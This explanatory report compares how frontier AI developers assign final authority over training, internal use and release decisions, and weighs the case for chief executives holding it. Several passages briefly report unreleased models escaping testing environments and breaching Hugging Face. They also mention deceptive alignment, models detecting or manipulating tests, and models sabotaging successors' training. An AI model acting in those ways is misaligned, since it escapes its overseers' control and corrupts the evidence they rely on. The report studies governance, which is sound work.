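# Chief Executives as Final Decision-Makers on Frontier AI Safety

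## What a go or no-go decision on a frontier model involves

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Companies that build such models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, repeatedly make go/no-go decisions about whether to proceed with a model, delay it or stop. These decisions can concern training the model, using it inside the company or releasing it to the public. Safety staff sometimes want to wait when the rest of the company wants to ship. At several leading developers, the chief executive settles such disagreements, alone or with one other officer, and has final authority, meaning that the decision takes effect without anybody else's approval.

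Staff at two of these companies were openly worried about the arrangement by late 2026. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen unnamed sources, who said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some people in the debate favoured keeping future models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Researchers and employees also feared that executives would choose profit over safety. This fear is better evidence of staff mistrust than of anything executives have done. Both companies replied that they were prepared to slow down.

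### Frameworks, thresholds and safeguards

Most large developers have published a policy, called a safety framework, on how they intend to make these decisions. It covers which model capabilities are dangerous, what safeguards those capabilities require and who decides. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve of these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development.

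A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards under a framework. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, a model crosses one threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.

Safeguards reduce the risk from a model's abilities. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, run classifiers (separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers) and check who gets access. They also protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's restrictions, so weak security undermines the other safeguards.

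The frameworks mostly require a developer to hold back a model that crosses a threshold before adequate safeguards are ready. OpenAI has two levels of threshold. At the lower level, it requires safeguards before release. At the higher level, it also requires them during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

METR proposed these frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one on 19 September of that year. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes that first version as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic also committed to pause if the safeguards were not ready in time. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks. Legislators in California,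 New York and the European Union later built on the same approach.

### The points at which a developer can stop a model

A developer can halt work on a model at several points before release. The earliest is before pretraining, the long first phase of training in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Anthropic delayed a model at this point in November 2026. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to allow time to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment, or how well its behaviour matches what people intend. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that no security incident had prompted the delay.

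Once training is under way, staff can test intermediate versions of the model. Microsoft, for instance, runs an early assessment during pretraining and repeats it when pretraining ends and again before release. If a test shows that the model is already too capable for the company's security to protect, that is a reason to pause. METR thinks developers can catch some problems only at this stage, such as deceptive alignment, where a model appears to share its developer's aims while people are watching but secretly pursues others.

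The trained model then goes to the company's own staff, who may use it to write code, run experiments and help build its successors. The company can grant this access in stages. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei on a case in which Anthropic "delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model" and limited the model's use while testing continued and staff strengthened their monitoring. Anthropic has also adopted an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research into more capable ones.

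Public release is the stopping point that outsiders notice. Even this decision is seldom a plain yes or no, because a developer can release the model to a small group of trusted users first, or block its answers in one dangerous field. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of all new frontier models. Amodei wrote that the company's classifiers for catching misuse were not yet good enough for more capable models.

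After release, the developer can still restrict or withdraw a model. A major change, such as letting customers retrain the model or publishing its weights, calls for a fresh decision. Publishing the weights is far harder to reverse than allowing retraining, because the developer cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded. Governments can also intervene after release. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) reported in June 2026 that the White House had shut down Anthropic's flagship models.

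### Why training and internal use matter as much as a launch

A model can do harm before any customer has access to it. Johnson writes that over the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies turned out to have escaped internal testing environments, and some had broken into real-world systems while pursuing an objective. According to Mills, unreleased models were behind some of the industry's most serious incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some employees favour keeping the strongest models in-house, but these incidents count against treating that as a safe middle course. An Anthropic spokesperson also told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

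Theft is a second reason for caution, because the weights are worth stealing from the moment they exist. A third is sabotage by the model itself. Anthropic considers this risk most relevant, in the near term, to models that AI companies use heavily themselves, since such a model could interfere with the training of its successors and with the evidence about their safety. If that happened, a mistaken decision to allow internal use would also damage every later decision, because the people deciding on release would be relying on test results that the model had helped to produce.

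Internal use also affects the speed of the whole field. A model that accelerates AI research brings forward every other danger on a framework's list, so the choice of stopping point matters. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the effect of Anthropic's two delays using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how AI may develop. The six-week postponement of pretraining delayed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, largely because other research continues in the meantime. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic applied it throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress, delaying full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

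These are medians from wide distributions. They also compare a single delay with a repeated one, and Lifland thinks the forecasting model somewhat understates the effect of the pretraining delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", but he was comparing it with the few months that usually separate the leading American companies. The two judgments are compatible, because a delay can use up a good part of a company's lead and still hardly change the date at which dangerous capabilities appear.

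### Why the evidence rarely settles the matter

Who holds final authority matters much more because tests of dangerous capabilities do not always give clear answers. If a model completes a dangerous task, testers know it has the ability, but if it fails, it may lack the ability or testers may not have found the right prompt, tools or extra training to bring it out. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. Anthropic adds that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests.

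The thresholds are hard to define precisely. Anthropic has one for models that automate AI research, and counts it as crossed if, among other possibilities, AI progress runs at double its normal rate. Suppose that in a normal year developers triple the computing power behind their models and triple the efficiency of their methods, so that effective scale grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double that rate, two years of growth would happen in one, and effective scale would grow 9 × 9 = 81 times.

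That part is arithmetic, but Anthropic's staff must also estimate how fast progress would have been without significant help from AI, which nobody can observe, and judge whether automation plausibly accounts for much of the difference. The threshold also applies if they only expect the doubling. Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July, and conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

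Even if the staff agree on what the model can do and how well the safeguards work, they still have to judge how much remaining risk is tolerable. METR noted in March 2025 that there was no consensus on an acceptable level. Anthropic has since stopped listing specific controls for future models and instead recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety. It admits that parties may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. Several developers also weigh the remaining risk against the model's benefits, and they can't make that comparison with a laboratory test.

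So the person with final authority is usually exercising judgment, but this doesn't mean that person should work for the company. Amodei has proposed letting government block training, internal use and release. Lifland expects contested judgment calls under that system too, given the state of the science, but still prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own activities.

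### The people and bodies involved

Titles differ between companies, but the same roles recur.

- The evaluation team tests the model and its safeguards and writes up the results.
- The advisory group, an internal body, reviews the evidence and recommends a decision but cannot impose it.
- The designated safety officer runs the framework from day to day, and at Anthropic decides jointly with the chief executive.
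- The chief executive makes the go/no-go decision or delegates it to someone else.
- The board of directors can dismiss the chief executive, and at some companies can overturn a particular decision.
- Shareholders elect the directors, and can sell their shares if they dislike the results.
- A regulator can demand information or impose penalties and, where the law allows, order a company to stop.

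The frameworks operate within ordinary company law. In an American corporation, the board has the legal power to run the business, but directors meet only occasionally, so they appoint a chief executive to handle the daily work. The chief executive owes the company care and loyalty, must follow the board's lawful instructions, and must tell directors what they need to know to oversee the business. The duty to inform may be the most important of these for a decision about a dangerous model, because directors seldom see raw test results and may not know that anyone objected unless management or staff tell them.

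The board owes its duties to the company and its shareholders. Directors have to inform themselves before they decide, and act in good faith for the company and not for private gain. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, the courts generally take this to mean increasing the company's value for shareholders over time. A board can therefore approve a costly delay if it believes that a disaster would cost shareholders more. The delay is harder to defend if the board admits that shareholders will lose by it and only the public will gain.

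This duty is different in a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Anthropic, whose chief executive wrote *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), is one. Delaware's statute also requires directors to consider the people whom the company's conduct materially affects. They may therefore hold back a model to protect the public even if shareholders lose money. However, the statute does not rank these interests, so directors who believed that a model would do a great deal of good could cite the same duty in favour of releasing it. The board holds this duty, but where the chief executive can approve a launch alone, the other directors may have no chance to weigh these interests until after the release.

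## Who makes the final decision at each developer

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the designated safety officer, called the Responsible Scaling Officer, must both approve the risk assessment for a frontier model. OpenAI requires approval from only one person, either the chief executive or someone the chief executive has chosen. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have described councils, leadership teams or groups of executives without identifying the person who makes the final decision. The companies also differ on who may amend the framework, which matters because a chief executive who can change the rules is less bound by them.

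### Anthropic's two approvers

Anthropic put version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* into effect on 8 July 2026. The decision procedure centres on the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. In each report, the company describes what its models can do, what safeguards it has and whether it believes the benefits justify the remaining risk.

Internal specialists assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues then comment on weak methods and gaps in the analysis, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders to comment too. The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the officer, who "make the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any development or release plans that depend on it.

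The two approvers must then promptly send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees that can appoint a majority of Anthropic's directors. The comments let directors and trustees see whether the approvers went ahead despite specialists' objections. Neither body ordinarily has a vote before the decision is made.

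Outside reviewers also normally comment after the approvers have decided. When the policy calls for an external review, Anthropic gives reviewers the report within a week of sending it to the board and the trust, and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. The company hopes to move towards finishing these reviews before the board and trust consider the report, and may later require this.

If a model is ready for launch between two Risk Reports and is significantly more capable than every model whose risks Anthropic has publicly analysed, the company must publish an analysis of it. If Anthropic concludes that a model in internal use significantly raises the risks from misalignment or automated research, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Anthropic does not say who approves either kind of analysis. The officer's general duties partly cover this, since they include approving "relevant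 model development or deployment decisions", but the policy does not define which decisions are relevant.

The next Risk Report must also explain how the company made certain decisions between reports to use a model internally, and whether those decisions still seem reasonable. This review can correct a pattern of bad decisions, but it happens too late to prevent the ones it covers.

### Whether the officer can block the chief executive

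The most natural reading is that the officer can hold a model back by refusing approval. Anthropic gives the decision to the chief executive and the officer together, and separately lists approval among the officer's duties. Requiring that approval would have little point if the chief executive could go ahead without it.

However, Anthropic has published no rule for a disagreement between the chief executive and the officer. The policy does not state that one refusal is final, set out a procedure for taking the dispute to the board or give the chief executive a casting vote. It also does not specify who appoints the officer, how long the officer serves or who can dismiss them. If the officer ultimately answers to the chief executive, as staff in most companies do, the chief executive could overcome a refusal by replacing the officer with someone more willing to agree.

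Doing so would be hard to hide. At least 200 employees receive the complete Risk Report, and the board and trust receive the internal comments. Staff can also report suspected breaches of the policy, anonymously or by name. They can choose who receives the report, and the options include at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If a report concerns the officer's conduct, the recipients must include a board member. The policy has no such requirement for reports about the chief executive, but the board gets quarterly updates on all reports and prompt notice of any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk.

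Elsewhere in the document, Anthropic treats chief executives as a possible danger. For models that can automate AI research, it recommends that developers restrict the ability of staff, "up to and including the company's CEO", to bypass internal rules on how people use the models. These controls address misuse of existing models and would not stop a chief executive from approving a model too early.

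Anthropic's chief executive cannot loosen its Responsible Scaling Policy alone. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so the trust gives its views but has no veto. Even with board approval required, Anthropic brought five versions of the policy into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026.

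Some of those changes added checks and others removed them. According to Anthropic (2026), the company's public log of revisions, April's version 3.2 gave the trust the power to request external reviews and approve the choice of reviewers. Before July's version 3.4, all staff with regular clearance received a completely unredacted report. That version guaranteed one to only 200 people, with a lightly redacted copy for the rest. Anthropic's reason was that some information relevant to risk is too sensitive to circulate throughout a growing company.

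### When rivals' models are part of the argument

According to the marginal risk argument, releasing a model adds little danger because rivals' models pose the same danger anyway. Anthropic accepts this argument with conditions. If the company judges that AI systems like its own are creating a high level of risk across the industry, and it goes ahead partly because of this argument, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' in its Risk Report, explain how the comparison affected its judgment, and set out any benefits of continuing. It must also describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

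If the argument "plays a major role" in the decision, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report, in addition to the chief executive and the officer. This is the only case in which the policy requires a body outside management to agree before the company goes ahead.

There is a good reason to be stricter here, though Anthropic does not state it. Every developer can use the marginal risk argument at the same time, and if each points to the others, each can justify releasing a model it would not release on the model's own merits. Anthropic also worries about the opposite outcome, in which a careful developer pauses, less careful ones continue, and the companies with the weakest protections set the pace. Requiring two more bodies to agree keeps the argument available but makes it harder for executives to use it as a routine excuse.

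One weakness of the rule is that somebody must decide whether the argument played a major role or only a part. Anthropic does not specifically assign that decision. It presumably falls to the officer, who makes judgment calls on how to interpret the policy and is one of the two people whose decision the board and trust would be checking. Directors and trustees who disagreed might find out only after the model was in use.

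Executives can also avoid the rule by choosing a different justification. Suppose a model's classifiers block most dangerous requests and a rival sells a similar model with weaker protection. The approvers could write that the classifiers keep the risk acceptable and mention the rival only in passing. That would be fine if they believed it, but an outsider would struggle to tell whether they had actually approved the model because of the rival's product.

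Anthropic has also committed to delay as needed if it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses its threshold for automating AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. It would delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The company concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether it is in this position and will have to use its best judgment.

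### OpenAI's single decider

OpenAI's main framework, version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), gives the chief executive final authority after an advisory group makes a recommendation. Staff first run automated tests on every model the framework covers and collect the results in a Capabilities Report. A second document, the Safeguards Report, describes how the model could cause severe harm, how well the planned safeguards work, and how much risk would remain.

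Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes as a cross-functional team of internal safety leaders. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed a capability threshold, or ask for deeper research, such as laboratory studies or tests by outside experts. It then considers the safeguards and may recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find them inadequate and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. OpenAI wants the group to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk of severe harm.

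The group's recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which OpenAI defines as "the CEO or a person designated by them". That person makes every final decision, including whether to release a model and whether to accept the remaining risk. OpenAI sets no conditions on whom the chief executive may designate, so the delegate could be a safety specialist or an executive responsible for releasing products.

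OpenAI Leadership appoints the members of the group that advises it to one-year terms. It also appoints the group's chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. Leadership can act without the group's participation, and OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster". The group therefore cannot veto a release or delay one by declining to finish its review.

The group has some influence beyond giving advice. When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the group makes the final decision, so it can require a doubtful case to go through the process. OpenAI must also document the group's reasoning. Employees can request a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information, so a chief executive who overruled the group would find it hard to hide that from staff.

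OpenAI's chief executive reports to the board. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees model safety and can review decisions and demand information. The board can overturn management's go/no-go decisions, but OpenAI does not require the board or the committee to approve a release in advance.

OpenAI also does not require another approver for the marginal risk argument. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm what happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions are stricter in substance than Anthropic's because they set a minimum level of protection relative to the rival, but Anthropic's procedure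 is stricter because people outside management have to agree.

OpenAI uses the same process to amend the framework. The advisory group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, and then the chief executive or a delegate decides. The board could presumably reverse an amendment, but the framework does not require the board to approve one.

### OpenAI's legal framework and the unfinished rewrite

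In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company intends to comply with California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. The dangers it covers include those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, OpenAI must not deploy the model until it has added enough safeguards to bring the risk down. The company must also record why it considers the risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that conclusion.

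The new document leaves the final decision with the chief executive or a delegate. For details of who governs releases, it refers readers to the appendix of the *Preparedness Framework* that grants this authority. When OpenAI (2026) announced the document, it called the older framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

The May document mainly adds oversight by legal entities. The board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides OpenAI's models in the European Union, oversees these risks for EU purposes. Several officials can propose amendments, including the general counsel and the head of preparedness, and the legal department manages the process. Material amendments go to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board "for oversight". OpenAI does not make clear whether either body can refuse an amendment.

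Three months later the company announced that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that it was doing so because an unreleased OpenAI model had breached Hugging Face and there were signs that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the critical level of cyber capability. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI had underestimated what the escaped model could do and so had not been monitoring it. It has since made closer monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, so some of its working rules are already stricter than the published framework.

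In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had no models at the Critical level, the higher of its two thresholds, and that it expected to update the framework before any model got there. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to receive that rating. The announcement linked to the April 2025 version of the framework, so OpenAI was handling Astra under rules it had planned to revise beforehand.

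The replacement does not appear to have come out by early December. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, an organised argument, backed by evidence, about a system's risks. OpenAI was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* summarised the company's safeguards from research to release. Until a new version comes out, the April 2025 appendix remains the best published guide to who decides.

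The people around the chief executive have changed more than the framework's text. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that an executive in charge of both research and safety would replace the departing head of safety. The framework relies on the head of safety to help the advisory group oversee it. If that person also runs research, they are responsible both for making models more capable and for warning when they are too dangerous.

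*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, and OpenAI's reply that the team remains. The advisory group was evidently still in place in October, when Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed, addressed *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to it, the Safety and Security Committee and a Mission Advisory Council, on the grounds that all three bodies were responsible for overseeing safety. The appendix on decision-making does not mention the council, so the council's role, if any, in approving a model is unclear.

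### Councils, leadership teams and unnamed executives

Other developers have published less about who makes the final decision. The wording below comes from frameworks issued in 2025. Companies revise these documents often, so some of the roles may have changed since then.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* leaves approval to corporate governance bodies. When a model reaches a level requiring action, one of these bodies reviews the response plan, and the model cannot be generally released until the appropriate body finds the safety case adequate. The February 2025 version listed three councils as examples, including Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council. It did not explain how a council decides or whether a chief executive can overrule it. Because Google DeepMind is part of Google, even a statement that "the chief executive" decides would leave unclear whether this meant the head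 of the laboratory or the head of Google.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, also from February 2025, gives the decision to a leadership team. Research and product teams first review the remaining risk, with help from other specialists where necessary. The leadership team can then ask for more testing, require more safeguards or approve the release. Meta did not state who sits on the team.

Under Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* of February 2025, the executive officers responsible for the company's AI governance programme, or their delegates, make the final decision. The framework does not name these officers. They act on a recommendation that must include, among other things, the case that the model's benefits outweigh its remaining risk. Microsoft's Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews changes to the framework before the company adopts them.

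Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, from the same month, requires the evaluation team to report a crossed threshold to the chief security officer, legal counsel and the senior vice president over the model's developers. Senior leadership approves the safeguards before release and reviews the evidence that they work as part of a go/no-go decision. Amazon did not say whether that leadership group includes the chief executive.

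xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 had the least on this point. The company planned to appoint "risk owners" responsible for reducing particular dangers, such as help with weapons or loss of control over a model. It did not clearly identify who would approve a release if a risk owner objected.

In China, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that trains its own models, published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* with the safety organisation Concordia AI in July 2025. The framework offers guidance for developers in general, so it does not establish who makes the final decision at any particular one.

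When a company names only a council or "leadership" as the decision-maker, the chief executive probably still has final authority in practice. The members of such groups usually report to the chief executive, who can overrule them unless the board or a binding rule prevents it. The vague wording makes it harder for outsiders to hold anyone responsible, because they cannot tell whether the chief executive approved a model, left the decision to others or never heard about the dispute.

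The table sets out the roles at each company. A dash means that the framework does not clearly assign the role.

| Developer and version | Who recommends | Who decides | Who else must approve | Who is only told | Who can reverse | Who can amend the framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Internal specialists, with comments from colleagues | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and trust, if the marginal risk argument plays a major role | Board and trust, in other cases | — | Board, consulting the trust, on a proposal from the chief executive and officer |
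| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Nobody | Staff who request a summary; the board committee has access and can review | Board | Chief executive or a delegate, advised by the group |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | — | A corporate governance body | — | — | — | — |
| Meta, February 2025 | Research and product teams, with other reviewers | A leadership team | — | — | — | — |
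| Microsoft, February 2025 | Staff who assess the model | Executive officers for AI governance, or delegates | — | — | — | Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews changes |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Evaluation team reports its findings | Senior leadership | — | — | — | — |
| xAI, August 2025 | — | — | — | — | — | — |

Anthropic's board still has its ordinary powers under company law, even though the policy contains no procedure for reversing a decision.

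### One borderline model at Anthropic and OpenAI

In a hypothetical case, a developer's new model sometimes gives a beginner useful help with a biological weapon. The developer's classifiers block nearly all of these answers, but testers get past them in 3 attempts out of 200. Specialists disagree about whether that success rate is tolerable. A rival already sells a model of similar ability with weaker classifiers. The chief executive wants a general release, but the senior safety staff want to restrict the model to trusted users while they improve the classifiers.

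At Anthropic, specialists write up the evidence, colleagues add their criticisms, and the Responsible Scaling Officer reads both. If the officer refuses to approve a general release, the release should stop, because Anthropic requires a determination from both the officer and the chief executive. The chief executive can try to persuade the officer, accept a restricted release or raise the matter with the board, but has no published procedure for going ahead alone.

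If the officer then gives way mainly because the rival's model is already available, the marginal risk argument has played a major role, so the board and trust must approve the Risk Report along with the two executives. If new tests of the classifiers persuade the officer instead, the two executives can approve the release themselves and tell the board and trust afterwards.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group concludes that the model has reached the lower threshold, High. It finds the safeguards inadequate and recommends access for trusted users only. OpenAI requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before it releases a model at this level, so the chief executive cannot simply set that standard aside. However, the chief executive can decide that 3 successes in 200 attempts meet the standard. The advisory group has no vote on that decision, and the model can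 be released generally the same day. Only the board could then reverse the decision.

The chief executive might also cite the rival's model as a reason to lower the requirement. OpenAI would then have to confirm the facts about the rival, check that the overall risk would not meaningfully rise and acknowledge the change publicly. Its classifiers are already stronger than the rival's, which meets the requirement to remain more protective. No additional person has to agree. As at Anthropic, though, executives who believe the safeguards are good enough regardless of the rival can avoid these extra conditions by not citing it.

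If the safety staff are content to release a model, a chief executive who wants to wait can still hold it back at either company without persuading anyone else. This is because Anthropic's chief executive is one of two people who must approve a release, and OpenAI's can reject the advisory group's recommendation to release.

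## The case for leaving the final decision to the chief executive

The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI can already hold a model back without anyone's agreement, so the dispute over final authority is about the power to go ahead with one. OpenAI's framework gives the chief executive that power but doesn't explain why, and Anthropic says only that it wants its governance measures to promote accountability. A fuller case would rest on the chief executive's accountability, speed, knowledge of the whole company, and control of money and staff.

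### Accountability

If a release goes badly wrong, directors and investigators need to know whom to question. When one named person made the decision, they can ask what that person knew, who objected and why the release went ahead. The board can dismiss the person if the answers are poor. If a committee decided, each member can say that they relied on the others, or that they had doubts but went along with the majority.

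A 2022 commentary in Fortune said that "the most critical step in managing A.I. risks" is to make top management, led by the chief executive, accountable for AI decisions. But it also proposed a review board whose decisions the company would enforce. A chief executive can be accountable for the consequences of a decision without having made it alone.

Naming the decider makes a company easier to scrutinise. Samadi (2026), in *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*, argues that OpenAI's framework creates "an accountable decision point", because outsiders can ask which reports and which approval lay behind a release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI 75% for its go/no-go procedure, partly because the company makes clear who decides and on what basis. It gave OpenAI 0% on an equally weighted criterion, whether the company has a management-level risk committee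 that meets regularly, so the scorers did not treat a named decider as a substitute for such a committee.

Some evidence that people hide in groups comes from finance. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, describe mutual fund managers who stay close to the consensus in the belief that "they can't fire all of us". These managers were making separate decisions, so the example applies better to rival companies than to committees. If five chief executives release similar models and one model causes a disaster, the chief executive responsible can still say that the decision was normal for the industry, even though each company had named a single decider.

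### When being answerable improves a decision

The accountability argument also assumes that people decide better when they expect to answer for the result. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the research and found that accountability can reduce bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse, depending on the conditions. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, later told Government Executive (2017) that "most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice." According to Tetlock, people think more self-critically if they know before deciding that they will have to explain themselves to an audience they respect. It also helps if they don't know the audience's views and feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

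Tetlock and Mellers list both benefits and harms of accountability. Accountable people have given better-calibrated probability estimates and paid more attention to evidence against their own views. They have also become more defensive, put more money into failing projects and avoided risk indiscriminately. Hall (2015) adds flawed performance evaluations to the harms. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* is more encouraging. It covers 266 experiments published between 1970 and 2016 and reports many desirable effects on individual decisions, though it cautions that behavioural findings do not always carry over to public administration. They may not carry over to AI companies either.

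A chief executive meets only some of Tetlock's conditions. They know in advance that they will answer for a release, but they usually also know what investors want and may already have promised customers a launch date. *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with working advertising staff in a simulated meeting, found that accountability did not always lead managers to emphasise the most accurate information, and could also encourage them to emphasise what was acceptable to the people they answered to.

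A chief executive formally answers to the board but also needs the support of investors, large customers and staff. Most of the people a catastrophe would harm belong to none of these groups and cannot question or dismiss anyone. A chief executive may therefore be held far more accountable for missing a revenue target than for putting those people at risk.

Blaming a chief executive when a release goes wrong is a form of outcome accountability, in which people answer for results. Under process accountability, they answer for how they reached the decision. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) compared the two in a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand people. The researchers randomly assigned forecasters to answer for their accuracy, their methods, both or neither. Participants could make forecasts on up to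 137 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date.

Forecasters who were held accountable did better than those who were not, and those held accountable for accuracy did better than those held accountable for their methods. The gap grew over time. This supports holding chief executives accountable for results. However, the forecasters repeatedly found out whether they had been right, while a chief executive deciding about rare catastrophes may never find out.

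Suppose each release by a careless chief executive has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and each release by a careful one has a 0.2% chance. After ten releases, the careless executive has about an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of having caused no catastrophe, and the careful one has about a 98% chance. A board that looked only at results usually couldn't tell them apart.

*The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022) pooled nine experiments with 1,080 participants and found no significant overall difference between holding people accountable for outcomes and holding them accountable for process. Outcome accountability worked better on complex tasks and process accountability on simple ones. Release decisions are complex, which again favours outcome accountability. But results varied widely even among similar tasks. One of the nine experiments was also Chang and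 colleagues' tournament, so this is not fully independent support.

A board can hold a chief executive to both standards. Before each release, it could ask for a written account of the evidence and of the objections the chief executive rejected, and judge that account whether or not anything later goes wrong. Anthropic's board and trust receive much of this material, but only after the decision. Tetlock's conditions are a reason to ask the questions earlier and to have them asked by people who have not revealed their own views. Neither change requires the chief executive to decide alone, because Anthropic's joint approval still leaves two named people to question.

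### Speed

A company may have only hours to respond if an attacker is copying a model's weights, or if users have found a way around its safeguards. The chief executive is available every day, but directors have other jobs and meet only occasionally. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says that when a risk of severe harm develops rapidly, the company can ask its Safety Advisory Group for an urgent review, and the group's chair should coordinate an immediate response with the chief executive or the chief executive's delegate.

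These emergencies mostly call for stopping or restricting something. A mistaken three-day halt costs revenue and annoys customers, but the company can end it, whereas it may be unable to undo a mistaken release. Urgency is therefore a good reason to let the chief executive stop a model, and to give the same power to the security and safety staff who may notice the problem first. OpenAI goes further by letting its chief executive act without the advisory group on any decision, including an ordinary launch.

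Some emergencies require a company to deploy a model quickly. It may need to replace a faulty model that is already doing harm. It may also want to give a model that finds software flaws to the people who maintain the software, before attackers find the same flaws. A board could authorise the chief executive in advance to take narrow, reversible steps like these, which the board would then review within days. A general release rarely needs such advance authority, because the company spends weeks or months preparing it and directors can plan to meet.

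Defenders can reply that even a short delay matters when rivals are close behind. If a company has a three-month lead, waiting a week for directors to decide uses up about 8% of it. That is a real loss, though a board that knows the launch date can avoid most of it. GovAI suggested that Anthropic could require board approval before deploying models above a certain capability level, and judged that this would be a relatively small burden.

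In *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, Caputo (2024) argues for insulating safety teams from the chief executive but concedes that this could reduce "energy in the executive", an American legal phrase for the ability to act decisively. Caputo adds that friction and spending on safety also divert resources from delivering AI's benefits. This objection is stronger against a body that must approve every small change than against one that reviews a few major releases a year.

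### Judgment about the whole company

Holding back a model affects more than safety. The company may lose revenue that it needs to pay for computing power, a government may be relying on the model, and researchers may leave for a rival. Specialists in biological weapons or cyberattacks cannot be expected to know all this. The chief executive hears from every department and can also consider whether a delay would let a less careful company take the lead.

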